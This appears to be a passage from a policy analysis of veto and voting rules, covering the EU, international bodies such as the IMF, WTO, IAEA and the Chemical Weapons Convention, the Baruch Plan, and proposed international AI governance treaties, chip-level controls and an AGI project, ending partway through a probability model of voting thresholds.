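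The Single European Act of 1986 is a more useful precedent, because governments with a veto agreed to limit it. At the Milan summit in June 1985, the Italian prime minister, Bettino Craxi, unexpectedly called a vote on whether to negotiate a new treaty. Starting the negotiations required only a simple majority, and Britain, Denmark and Greece lost by seven votes to three. Any of the three could still have refused to ratify the resulting treaty.

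European governments ratified the Single European Act because the veto was blocking something they wanted, or because they got something in return. Margaret Thatcher's government wanted a single market more than any other, and other countries' vetoes were blocking it. Taxes, workers' rights and the free movement of people stayed under unanimity. An outvoted state could also keep its own stricter rules on matters such as health and the environment, under the Commission's supervision. Greece and other poorer members were promised more regional aid, and governments doubled it two years later.

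Governments did use a passerelle clause under an earlier treaty, when they agreed unanimously in December 2004 to move most rules on border checks and illegal immigration to qualified majority voting (QMV). They had agreed in 1997 to consider the switch after five years, so it came as no surprise. Britain, Denmark and Ireland could opt out of the resulting laws, so they had less reason to object. Legal immigration, on which Germany wanted to keep its veto, stayed under unanimity.

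### The letter of September 2026

Eleven governments tried to restart the debate after Orbán's defeat. Euronews' *11 EU countries demand end to 'obstructive' vetoes on foreign policy* (2026) reported on 1 September that Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Romania, Spain and Sweden had written to Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief. Hürriyet Daily News' *11 EU states push to curb foreign policy vetoes* quotes their warning that a culture of consensus must not prevent action, "otherwise we will have legitimacy but no strength".

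The letter asks governments to cooperate sincerely, to abstain constructively instead of vetoing, and to stop linking foreign policy to "substantially unrelated" disputes. It also proposes exploring the use of the passerelle clause to switch foreign policy decisions to majority voting. A government that wanted to block the switch would have to give "substantiated vital reasons".

The treaty does not require such reasons, so a government can block the clause just by withholding its consent. This is the main criticism in EUalive's *Ending the EU foreign-policy veto remains a mirage in the desert* (2026), which says the letter's other ideas are useful diplomatic hygiene but do not replace a government's right to refuse. The signatories, 11 of the 27 members with about 63% of the EU's population, also fell short of the qualified majority they want to adopt as the rule, which normally requires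 15 members with 65%. Italy and Poland did not sign, and neither did the Baltic states, which are among Ukraine's strongest supporters and have lost much to Hungarian vetoes.

Slovakia's prime minister, Robert Fico, gave the clearest refusal three days later, though he was responding to the Commission's plans to limit vetoes and did not mention the letter. At a press conference in Sofia, he called the veto a "red line" and said it kept the EU viable by forcing members to compromise, according to the Russian state media report *Премьер Словакии* (Белкин, 2026). According to the headline of a Bulgarian report, *Фицо след срещата с Радев* (Димитрова, 2026), he promised to sleep in Brussels if necessary to keep the veto.

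Fico's position shows why the bargain of 1986 would be hard to repeat. Thatcher gave up a veto to get a single market she wanted. Fico does not want tougher sanctions on Russia, so the prospect of faster decisions on them gives him no reason to give up his veto. A right to stay out, like the one that helped in 2004, might reassure a neutral country, but Fico wants to stop some of these policies for everyone.

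The signatories could have followed their own advice on linkage without changing any rule. Yet later that September two of them, France and Luxembourg, got the oligarchs Usmanov and Fridman removed from the sanctions list, apparently to settle their own problems.

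## What decision rules do other international bodies use?

The eleven governments that wrote to Kallas want to loosen a rule that can be changed only by unanimous agreement. Governments setting up other organisations have chosen everything from strict consensus to simple majorities. Some of these rules worked for decades and others broke down. The voting threshold was often not the main reason.

### Consensus at the Conference on Disarmament

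The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where 65 states negotiate arms control treaties, takes every decision by consensus, even on its yearly programme of work. Its rules do not provide for a vote if consensus fails. The consensus rule protects every member's security interests and was meant to keep the nuclear powers in the negotiations.

The Conference on Disarmament decides by consensus, and for a while this worked. The Conference finished the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1992, and by August 1996 it had a text for a treaty banning nuclear tests. India then blocked the text, so Australia took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The Conference has not completed a treaty since.

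The main proposal before the Conference on Disarmament has been a ban on producing more plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Around 2000, China would not negotiate on this unless the Conference also negotiated on weapons in space, which the United States refused to do. In May 2009 members agreed on a programme that included the production ban, but Pakistan would not accept the practical arrangements, and the programme lapsed at the end of the year.

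Pakistan argues that a ban would lock in India's larger stock of material. That is a real security interest, but Pakistan does not need a veto to avoid being bound, since it could refuse to ratify. The consensus rule also lets it stop the other 64 members from negotiating among themselves. Pakistan could answer that a finished treaty would bring heavy pressure to sign, much as Stalin worried about condemnation even without sanctions.

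Governments that wanted disarmament treaties negotiated them elsewhere, under rules that allowed a vote. They agreed to ban landmines in 1997, cluster munitions in 2008 and nuclear weapons in 2017. No nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear weapons ban, which supports the original argument for consensus, since a majority can write a disarmament treaty without the nuclear powers but cannot make them disarm.

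### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to countries in financial crisis. Its 191 members have votes mainly in proportion to their financial commitments, called quotas. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The International Monetary Fund* (2025), most everyday decisions, such as approving a loan, need half of the votes, and major ones need 85%. The United States has 16.49% of the votes, so it can block any major decision on its own.

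Any group of members with more than 15% of the votes can block a major IMF decision. The EU's members could do so together, but only the United States can do it alone. Governments have deliberately preserved this American veto by raising the share of votes needed to amend the IMF's charter from 80% to 85% as the American share shrank.

The 85% rule protects the terms on which members contribute money, and it has mostly delayed changes to those terms. In December 2010 the IMF's governors agreed to a reform package that would give emerging economies a larger share of the votes. The Congressional Research Service's *IMF Reforms* (2014) explains that key parts of the package needed acceptance by 113 members with 85% of the votes. Congress took five years to approve the package, which took effect in January 2016.

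The same thing is happening again. The IMF (2023) announced that its governors had approved a 50% increase in quotas in December 2023, with 92.86% of the voting power in favour. That total could not be reached without the United States, so it must have voted yes. But each member also has to consent formally to its own increase, and for the United States this requires an act of Congress. By 29 October 2025, 132 members with 72.78% of the quotas had consented, according to the IMF's *Extension of the Period for Consent Under the 16th GRQ*. *Bessent Urges IMF and World Bank to Refocus on Core Missions* (2026) reports that a year later the US Treasury was still working to get the measure through Congress.

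In practice, Congress holds the veto. Treasury secretaries of both parties supported the increase. Lawder and Shalal report that some Republicans think the deal favours China because it promises to revise the shares later, although it keeps the existing distribution for now.

The delay has done limited damage so far. The larger quotas would partly replace money the IMF already borrows from its members, and the IMF can still approve loans by simple majority. The United States cannot block a loan by itself, though the Congressional Research Service's *China's Role in the International Financial Institutions* (2026) cites studies suggesting that U.S. allies get better terms.

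The more serious problem is that IMF voting shares no longer match the world economy. China's share of global output rose from 3.6% in 2000 to 17.7% in 2024, but it has only about 6% of the votes. Analysts at Boston University calculated that if the IMF redistributed all quotas by its own formula, China would have 13.84% of the votes and the United States 13.99%, too little for a veto. They called this redistribution a non-starter in negotiations.

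China founded the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in 2016 partly out of frustration. China holds 26.4% of the votes there, and major decisions need 75%, so it has the same kind of veto.

### Intelsat's shrinking American share

Governments founded Intelsat in 1964 to run a global satellite network. Its history shows that a dominant state will sometimes accept a smaller share of the votes. Each member's votes depended on its use of the system, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes Intelsat as a model for an AI project, describes these rules in detail.

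| Period | American share of the votes |
|---|---|
| At the start, 1964 | 60.1% |
| Interim agreements, 1964–73 | Falling as members joined, but never below 50.5% |
| Definitive agreements, from 1973 | No more than 40%, whatever its use |

Under the interim agreements, the United States could decide ordinary matters alone and block any decision. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes. These had to include at least some Europeans, because Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%.

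For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell from 12.5% to 8.5% if members had not agreed after 60 days. The Europeans could therefore delay such a decision but not block it, as long as the other three allies sided with the United States. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

The definitive agreements also changed the board's voting rules. A substantive decision normally needed two thirds of the votes, so the United States could still have blocked one with a 40% share. But a decision could also pass if all but three of the governors supported it, however many votes those three had. The United States therefore needed at least three other governors on its side to be sure of blocking a decision.

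Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965, covered the whole world by 1969 and had almost no competition on international routes for more than a decade. Governments privatised it in 2001, after cheaper rivals had taken much of its business and the end of the Cold War had removed the United States' reason to support it.

The United States gave up its majority because it had promised to renegotiate. Its partners expected to be stronger later and accepted American control only for an interim period. The Americans cared most about the early decisions, especially the type of satellite. They also expected their technological lead to shrink, so they were giving up control they thought they would lose anyway. The IMF had no such interim period, and its members can postpone a change in voting shares indefinitely.

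### WTO rulings and the reversed default

The World Trade Organization (WTO) also works by consensus, but its founders reversed the rule for trade disputes, so that consensus is needed to block a ruling. Under its predecessor, the 1947 GATT agreement, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling. *Arrested Norm Development* recounts that in 1988 the European Community admitted this might seem "illogical".

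Since 1995, a World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling has taken effect unless every member present agrees to reject it, a rule lawyers call negative consensus. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* applies this rule both to setting up a panel of judges and to adopting the panel's report. Rejecting a ruling would require the winning side's agreement, so adoption is automatic in practice, and members have never rejected a ruling.

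A WTO member can block a request for a dispute panel only once. The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on new American tariffs and the United States refused. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, the WTO must set up the panel unless Brazil agrees to drop the request.

The WTO's founders kept ordinary consensus as the rule for appointing judges to its Appellate Body, so a single member can block an appointment. The body has seven seats, and three judges hear each appeal. The WTO's founding agreement lets members vote on many other matters when consensus fails, but not on these appointments. From 2017 the United States blocked every appointment. By 11 December 2019 the Appellate Body had too few judges to hear new appeals, and the last judge left in 2020.

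This veto has largely undone the reform of 1995. A panel's ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, and no appeal can now end, so a losing country can block a ruling by appealing. The United States did this after a panel ruled in January 2026 that some of its clean energy subsidies broke WTO rules (Naidu 2026, *Into the Void*).

The American government says the judges exceeded their powers. USTR, the office in charge of American trade policy, complained in 2020 that they ignored the 90-day limit on appeals, and in October 2026 the United States listed 56 cases in which it believed they had invented rights or obligations. Part of the complaint is that members have no realistic way to correct the court's legal errors when only unanimity can overturn a ruling. Members can adopt an interpretation of WTO law by a three-quarters majority, but never have. This left blocking appointments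 as one of the few effective ways to protest.

That explains why the United States would protest, but it is a weaker justification for closing the court to everyone else. On 24 November, 132 members proposed for the 102nd time that the WTO start filling the court's vacancies, and the United States again refused.

Some WTO members have set up a substitute in which arbitrators hear appeals. It covers 61 members and 60% of world trade, according to the European Union's *EU Statements as Delivered at the Regular DSB Meeting* (2026), but the United States has not joined. Countries still bring cases. They brought 13 in 2025, up from 10 the year before, according to MLex's *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (2026). A panel's findings can help them settle even if the loser could appeal.

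### Inspections that nobody has requested

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, any member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in that country, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it because the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the vote.

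The 1996 test-ban treaty, which has not come into force, has the opposite rule to the chemical weapons treaty. An inspection would need 30 votes in favour on a council of 51, so the accused state's friends could defeat it by persuading 22 members to abstain. Under the chemical weapons treaty, a hesitant government that abstains helps the inspection go ahead.

The voting rule removes the Council's power to protect a suspect, but in nearly thirty years no state has requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one would have to accuse another openly, might have to reveal secret intelligence, and would risk a challenge to its own military sites or chemical plants in return. The accused state can delay access for up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country, which may be enough time to remove evidence, and it can then present the empty site as proof of innocence.

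Supporters argue that the threat of an inspection deters cheating even if nobody uses the procedure. Its lack of use doesn't show whether they are right, but the threat did not deter Syria, which joined the treaty in 2013. The treaty organisation's investigators later found that the Syrian air force had used sarin in March 2017.

Members of the chemical weapons treaty dealt with Syria mainly through other procedures that also had no veto. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a joint UN inquiry that identified who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following June the treaty's members voted 82 to 24 to give their own organisation that task, and in April 2021 they voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights. Both decisions needed two thirds of the votes cast, and Syria's allies had too few votes to block them. A single ally could have blocked a suspension under the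 EU's Article 7.

### Two majorities under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To cover a new chemical, governments must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only those that ratify it. But they can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already covers by adopting an "adjustment", which binds every member after about six months. A state that opposes an adjustment must either comply or leave the treaty.

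If consensus fails, an adjustment needs two thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. Without this double majority, the roughly 150 developing countries could outvote the other 50 or so. The original 1987 rule instead required the two thirds to account for half of all consumption of the chemicals, which favoured rich countries. Governments changed it in 1990, when they needed China and India to join.

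The adjustments have been very effective. The 1987 treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main group of these chemicals. In 1990 governments agreed to end CFC use by 2000, and two years later they brought the date forward to 1996. Members have since phased out about 99% of the chemicals that the treaty originally set out to control, and the ozone layer is recovering.

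Governments have adopted every adjustment by consensus, so the double majority has never been used. It may still have helped, because a state that knows it can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. But agreement was also easier because industry found substitutes, a fund set up in 1990 paid developing countries' extra costs, and restrictions on trade with non-members made staying out expensive. The fund provided the kind of compensation that Buchanan and Tullock expected would make consent possible.

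### Majority votes at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its Board of Governors has 35 members, and states with advanced nuclear technology are always well represented, but none has a veto. The Board decides the budget and a few other matters by two thirds of the votes cast. A simple majority is enough to find that a state has broken its commitments and report it to the UN Security Council.

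| Board vote | State reported | For | Against | Abstaining | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 1993 | North Korea | 28 | 2 | 4 | Urged compliance, with no sanctions until 2006 |
| February 2006 | Iran | 27 | 3 | 5 | Imposed sanctions from December 2006 |
| June 2011 | Syria | 17 | 6 | 11 | Took no action |

The resolution on Syria passed with the support of fewer than half of the Board's members, because abstentions do not count. China and Russia voted against it. They also voted against the June 2025 resolution that again found Iran in breach, which passed by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions.

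Because the IAEA's Board of Governors decides by majority, a single great power cannot block a finding against a friendly state, but the agency cannot impose sanctions on a state it reports. That decision belongs to the Security Council, where the permanent members have a veto. This is probably one reason governments accept majority voting in the IAEA, since the permanent members lose little by being outvoted there. Even if the Council does not act, other governments can use a finding to justify their own sanctions.

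### The rules compared

| Body and decision | Rule | Who can block | Default outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on Disarmament, all decisions | Consensus | Any of 65 members | No negotiations | No treaty completed since 1996 |
| IMF, major decisions | 85% of weighted votes | The United States, or any group with over 15% | Existing quotas and rules stay | Reform of 2010 took five years; quota increase of 2023 still waiting |
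| Intelsat, important decisions, 1964–73 | United States plus 12.5%, or 8.5% for some after 60 days | The United States, or enough of its partners together | No new decision | Global coverage in five years; American majority ended in 1973 |
| WTO, dispute rulings | Adopted unless all members present object | Nobody alone until 2019; now the losing side, by appealing | Ruling takes effect, unless appealed | Automatic for 24 years, now easy to evade |
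| WTO, appointing appeal judges | Consensus | Any member | Seats stay empty | No working Appellate Body since December 2019 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, challenge inspection | Goes ahead unless 31 of 41 vote to stop it | 31 Council members | Inspection goes ahead | Never requested |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Two thirds, with majorities of developing and developed countries | Over a third of those voting, or half of either group | Existing limits stay | Rapid tightening, always by consensus |
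| IAEA Board, finding a breach | Majority of votes cast | Half of those voting | No finding | Findings passed over Chinese and Russian opposition; sanctions left to the Security Council |

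## What decision rules have been proposed for international AI bodies?

In 1946, eleven years before the IAEA was founded, the United States proposed a far stronger body for atomic energy, whose penalties no state could veto. AI governance researchers still study the proposal because it tried to control a dangerous new technology without a veto.

### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. His speech, in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, control uranium supplies, and license and inspect all other atomic activities. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of the ones it had, but only after the controls and penalties were in force.

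Baruch revised an earlier American study, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, he added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions. He saw that sanctions would raise the question of the veto and wanted an exception to it for atomic energy alone: "There must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". The treaty would list the violations in advance, such as possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants or running a dangerous project without a licence.

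His main argument was about speed. He thought another country might need several years to build a bomb from scratch, but a state that seized one of the Authority's own plants could do it in twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret. A long debate in the Security Council could take up much of that time.

Reporting from the period in Columbia Journalism School's *1946* describes how the penalties might have worked. The Authority would report serious violations to the treaty's members, the General Assembly and the Security Council, and a grave violation might give other states a right of self-defence. Self-defence needs no Council vote, so this route would have bypassed the veto without amending Article 27.

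### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, Andrei Gromyko proposed a treaty to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks, according to a report to Washington from Smith, the American ambassador in Moscow. This reversed the order Baruch had proposed, because the United States would have had to disarm before any system of control existed.

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* uses documents from Stalin's files to explain the Soviet position. Molotov condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly. The plan would have required the Soviet government to give up its veto in an organisation where it expected to lose most votes. In October a scientific adviser, Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, warned that the Soviet position looked weak because the government seemed to oppose all verification. Stalin then approved a proposal for permanent inspection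 bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet veto would presumably still have applied.

At the end of December the commission approved a report containing Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Historians disagree about how much the veto clause mattered. OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, stresses that the Soviet Union was unwilling to surrender its veto, though the Soviet government said it abstained because the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The Wilson Center emphasises that Stalin had started a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb. If so, the Soviet Union would have refused the plan even without the veto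 clause.

American motives are also in doubt, since Truman would not give up the bomb without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not build one. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied these negotiations for lessons about other powerful technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, but that this support can be "tenuous and cynical" (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Lessons from the Baruch Plan for Nuclear Weapons*, 2023).

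The clause may also have been unenforceable against the great powers, since punishing the Soviet Union or the United States by force would have meant a major war under any voting rule. Time reported that delegates privately called it "unrealistic". The clause would have made more difference in the case of a smaller violator allied with a permanent member. Baruch's failure is weak evidence that great powers will never give up a veto, because the two sides also disagreed about who should disarm first and whether to disarm at all.

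### A council of the United States and China

The most detailed AI proposal is a treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would prohibit building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which believes that anyone who built such a system with present methods would probably cause a catastrophe.

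The draft limits how much computation developers can use to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a limit many models had passed by 2025, and requires approval for anything above 10²² FLOP. Reaching 10²² FLOP would take about a week on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Article III creates an Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, and a technical body led by a Director-General. Any new decision by the Council needs the consent of every member. Each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gave nobody a veto:

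| | Earlier draft | Draft of November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Council members | The P5 and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Most decisions | Majority, after up to 24 hours of seeking consensus | Consensus |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Majority | Consensus |
| Appointing the Director-General | Two thirds | Consensus |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority | Consensus |
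| Role of other states | One vote each in a conference that sets policy and elects Council members | Advice, and a review conference every three years |

Under the earlier draft, eight of the fifteen members could have sent inspectors into the United States or China even if that country objected. Scher and colleagues now argue that power over the agreement should reflect "underlying geopolitical realities", because no AI agreement can work without those two countries. They also want to keep the Council small so that it can change the rules quickly.

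Both drafts let the Director-General immediately change the FLOP limits, the size at which chip clusters need monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if delay would pose a security risk. Under the November draft, an emergency change lapses after thirty days unless every Council member approves it. The text leaves unclear whether a member could use its general veto to end the change sooner, or whether the Director-General could reissue it after it lapsed.

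The technical body can make routine updates to most definitions and methods unless a Council member vetoes them. An emergency change, however, expires if China says nothing.

Scher and colleagues argue that consensus protects the agreement against short-term pressure to weaken it. It also makes the agreement harder to strengthen. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. At that rate, after two years 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what previously took nine times as much. The agreement restricts research to slow this trend, but if progress continued anyway, the countries would have to lower the limit, and either one could block the change.

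MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, describes the same rules and adds that the United States and China may remain the only Council members. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published the agreement in the proceedings of an AI conference in July.

### Inspections, force and everyone else

Article X of the AI agreement lets any member state request a "challenge inspection" of a suspected site, and the country concerned must give access within 24 hours of the Council's decision. Scher and colleagues modelled this on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reversed its default, so that an inspection goes ahead only by consensus. Nothing excludes the accused state from the decision, so the United States and China could each block an inspection on their own territory.

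The technical body would have to pass on everything it learns to the American and Chinese governments, which would check on each other with their own satellites and spies. Training runs anywhere in the world that use between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would also need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and either inspector could refuse.

The veto does not cover the use of force. Article XII lets a member state take "protective actions" on its own, including cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres, if it has credible evidence that anyone is trying to build superintelligence. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other means, such as sanctions, and it must explain publicly what it is attacking and when it will stop. Like the atomic proposals of 1946, the article relies on the right of self-defence.

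The Council reviews each action only after it has begun, and it needs consensus to find that a state acted wrongly, so the United States and China could each block a finding against themselves, but Britain and India could not. Scher and colleagues reply that states would use force against such a threat whatever the treaty said, and that spelling out the conditions makes deterrence clearer and abuse less likely. This reply is reasonable but incomplete. If China vetoed an inspection that the United States thought urgent, the remaining options would be intelligence gathering, sanctions and force, and the intelligence might not settle the question.

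Other states would have little protection from the two Council members. Under Article XIV, an amendment takes effect as soon as the Council agrees on it, and other states receive an explanation but have no vote. A state that objected could withdraw with twelve months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips, and it could still face protective actions afterwards. Each new Council seat would protect another country but also add a veto. Scher and colleagues accept that other powerful countries may demand seats before they join, and leave that to negotiation.

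### Rules built into AI chips

A government that loses a vote can usually refuse to comply. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how to make refusal much harder. It describes AI chips with an extra, tamper-resistant processor that enforces a set of rules. The rules might, for example, prevent a chip from training a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety checks.

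In the basic design, the chips accept new rules only if every member of a group of major states, the "approvers", has cryptographically signed the update. Each approver can therefore veto changes.

The rules also expire, perhaps every three months, so that nobody can keep using an old version. A chip that receives no update in time locks down. One approver could therefore threaten to shut down AI data centres around the world by withholding its signature. Aarne and Petrie propose letting a smaller number of approvers, such as a majority, extend the current rules without changing them. With five approvers, a new rule would need all five signatures, but an extension would need only three.

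Choosing the right number of signatures for an extension is difficult. If one were enough, a state could sign stricter rules for everybody and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If the number were too high, a few approvers could again demand concessions from the others in return for signing. Even a majority rule has this problem in a very small group, since two approvers out of three could make demands of the third.

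Aarne and Petrie also consider treating the lockdown as a benefit. AI research would then continue only while every approver agreed, and chips that ran existing models could keep working under more restrictive basic rules. They think this could be justified because advanced AI might put all of humanity at risk, but separating AI research from running existing models would be technically difficult.

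They favour unanimity among the approvers because it makes the rules harder to abuse. But it also lets the approver most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules can be. A larger group is more likely to include a very risk-tolerant state, so they would keep the group small and let the smaller countries act together as one approver.

The main alternative Aarne and Petrie examine is a vote in which an update needs k out of n votes, and some states may have more votes than others. A state can block an update by itself if all the others together have fewer than k votes, so it needs at least n − k + 1 votes. They give the figure as n − k, which is one too few. If an update needs 67 out of 100 votes, a state with 33 can't block it because the others have the 67 votes needed to pass it.

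| Votes needed, out of 100 | Votes one state needs to block alone |
|---|---|
| 51 | 50 |
| 67 | 34 |
| 85 | 16 |
| 100 | 1 |

The error does not affect their argument that every major state would insist on having enough votes to block. If a state lacked those votes, the others could agree on a rule that slowed down the chips or models used mainly in that state, either over a political quarrel or to make it share its technology. The negotiations would produce something close to a list of approvers anyway.

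They also give the opposite argument, that the power to outvote one state could stop it from becoming too dominant. States might accept this if they were unsure which of them would be outvoted. Buchanan and Tullock assumed similar uncertainty among people choosing a constitution, but the assumption fits AI badly because the United States and China already know they are ahead.

In Maggi and Morelli's model, reliable enforcement removes the main reason for unanimity. But a government that knows it could not disobey has more reason to demand a veto before it joins. It could still leave by making chips without the extra processor, though this would take time and the other members would probably notice.

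A veto would be most dangerous if held by a state that had secretly learned to bypass the rules on its own chips, because it could block the update that fixed the flaw and keep its advantage while every other state remained bound. Partly for this reason, Aarne and Petrie think a simpler agreement would probably be more stable, one in which chips only report their activity and each government decides how to respond to violations.

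### Votes in proportion to investment

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes building advanced AI jointly, the opposite of MIRI's aim. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people can. Members would invest in one project, modelled on Intelsat, and stop training the most advanced models anywhere else. The draft treaty requires permission for training above 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times MIRI's limit.

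| Shareholders | Share of the equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand and South Korea | 15% together |
| All countries in good standing | 10% |
| Other countries, companies and individuals that buy in later | 23% |

Votes are proportional to equity, but only countries can vote. Most decisions need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes, and include what values the AI should have, when to deploy it, and whether to release a model's weights (the numbers needed to run a copy).

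The main text also requires two thirds of the founding members, or six out of nine, to agree to major decisions. This would let any four other founders block a decision the United States supports. The draft treaty in the appendix omits this condition, so opponents would need more than a third of all votes to block a decision, and the other eight founders have only 15% between them.

Even the two-thirds rule could fail as a check on the United States. The draft does not specify whether companies' shares, which carry no votes, count towards the total. If they do not, and companies bought the whole 23%, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, enough to take major decisions by itself under the appendix.

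Forethought's main reason for the American majority is feasibility. The United States leads in AI and would probably dominate the technology without an international project, either directly or through its companies. A majority also allows quick decisions. The United States would also benefit from the project, since the other members would share the cost and supply skilled people. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to producing advanced chips, so they could also threaten to withhold supplies.

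Forethought acknowledges that such a small group of founders would be unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and it worries about bureaucracy and the concentration of power. It considers a UN-led project more legitimate but less feasible and more prone to deadlock in the Security Council. China could join later but not as a founder, because Forethought assumes the United States would not agree to that. An arrangement without China could lead to a race or a conflict.

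The obvious objection is that 52% of the vote would give the United States control of most decisions about a technology that could make the country far more powerful than its partners. Someone would also have to determine which decisions count as major. If that took only a simple majority, the United States could settle it alone, much as the permanent members could use the double veto to decide what was procedural.

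The plan to renegotiate is also less reassuring than it was for Intelsat, where the United States expected its technological lead to shrink. Forethought's treaty would last until 2045 or until five years after the project achieved AGI, whichever came first. If AGI quickly led to much more powerful systems, the American lead might be greater than ever when the talks began.

Forethought's proposal relies on physical safeguards as well as votes. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding member would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could run it unless two thirds of them agreed. These measures would protect the smaller members better than a voting rule that the United States could ignore after seizing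 the data centres. But if any founder could use the kill switches alone, each of them, including New Zealand, could shut down the project and would therefore have something close to a veto over it.

### How existing AI forums decide

None of these proposed bodies exists, and the forums that do exist mostly produce texts without legal force. Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, examined these forums up to mid-2025. Companies and researchers take part in many of the discussions, but governments have the final say over the agenda, the agreements and how to carry them out. The main exception is the EU's AI Act, which is binding. Governments could pass it by qualified majority voting (QMV) because it regulates products in the single market.

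A voting rule matters less when the outcome is not binding, because a government that dislikes a declaration on AI can let it pass and ignore it, or decline to sign.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and assess the evidence without prescribing policy. The Dialogue's two chairs write a summary at the end, and governments do not have to negotiate it line by line. In November 2024 nine countries and the EU launched a network of AI safety institutes. The network works on common methods for testing AI models, and each member decides how to use them.

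A veto has more effect in talks that could lead to binding rules. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where they decide by consensus. Natorski cites several studies of their difficulty in reaching agreement.

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" to keep AI under human control. Britain will pursue it as chair of the G20 in 2027. The G20 works by consensus, but in November 2025 most of its members adopted a declaration in Johannesburg despite a US boycott of the summit. Britain could also seek agreement without the United States, but this would leave out the government with the most influence over the leading AI companies.

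## Which decisions of an AI body should one state be able to block?

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China could each veto almost anything the AI body tried to do, including relaxing a training limit or pausing a dangerous training run. A veto makes the body more cautious when it keeps a limit in place but less cautious when it lets a dangerous run continue, so the case for a veto has to be made separately for each decision.

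One way to choose which decisions a single state should be able to block is to compare the damage from a mistaken approval with the damage from a mistaken refusal. How often a body makes each mistake depends partly on its voting rule.

### Five states and two kinds of mistake

Suppose five states vote on whether a developer may train a more powerful model. If the proposal is harmful, each state notices the danger and votes no with probability 0.6. If the proposal is harmless, each state objects by mistake with probability 0.1. The states judge independently and vote according to what they see.

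Suppose five states judge proposals independently, and each has a 40% chance of missing the danger in a harmful proposal and a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless one by mistake. If every state has a veto, a harmful proposal passes only when all five miss the danger, which has a probability of 0.4⁵, or about 1%. A harmless proposal passes only when none of the five objects, which has a probability of 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

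| Votes needed to approve | Harmful proposals stopped | Harmless proposals passed |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 99% | 59% |
| Four of five | 91% | 92% |
| Three of five | 68% | 99% |

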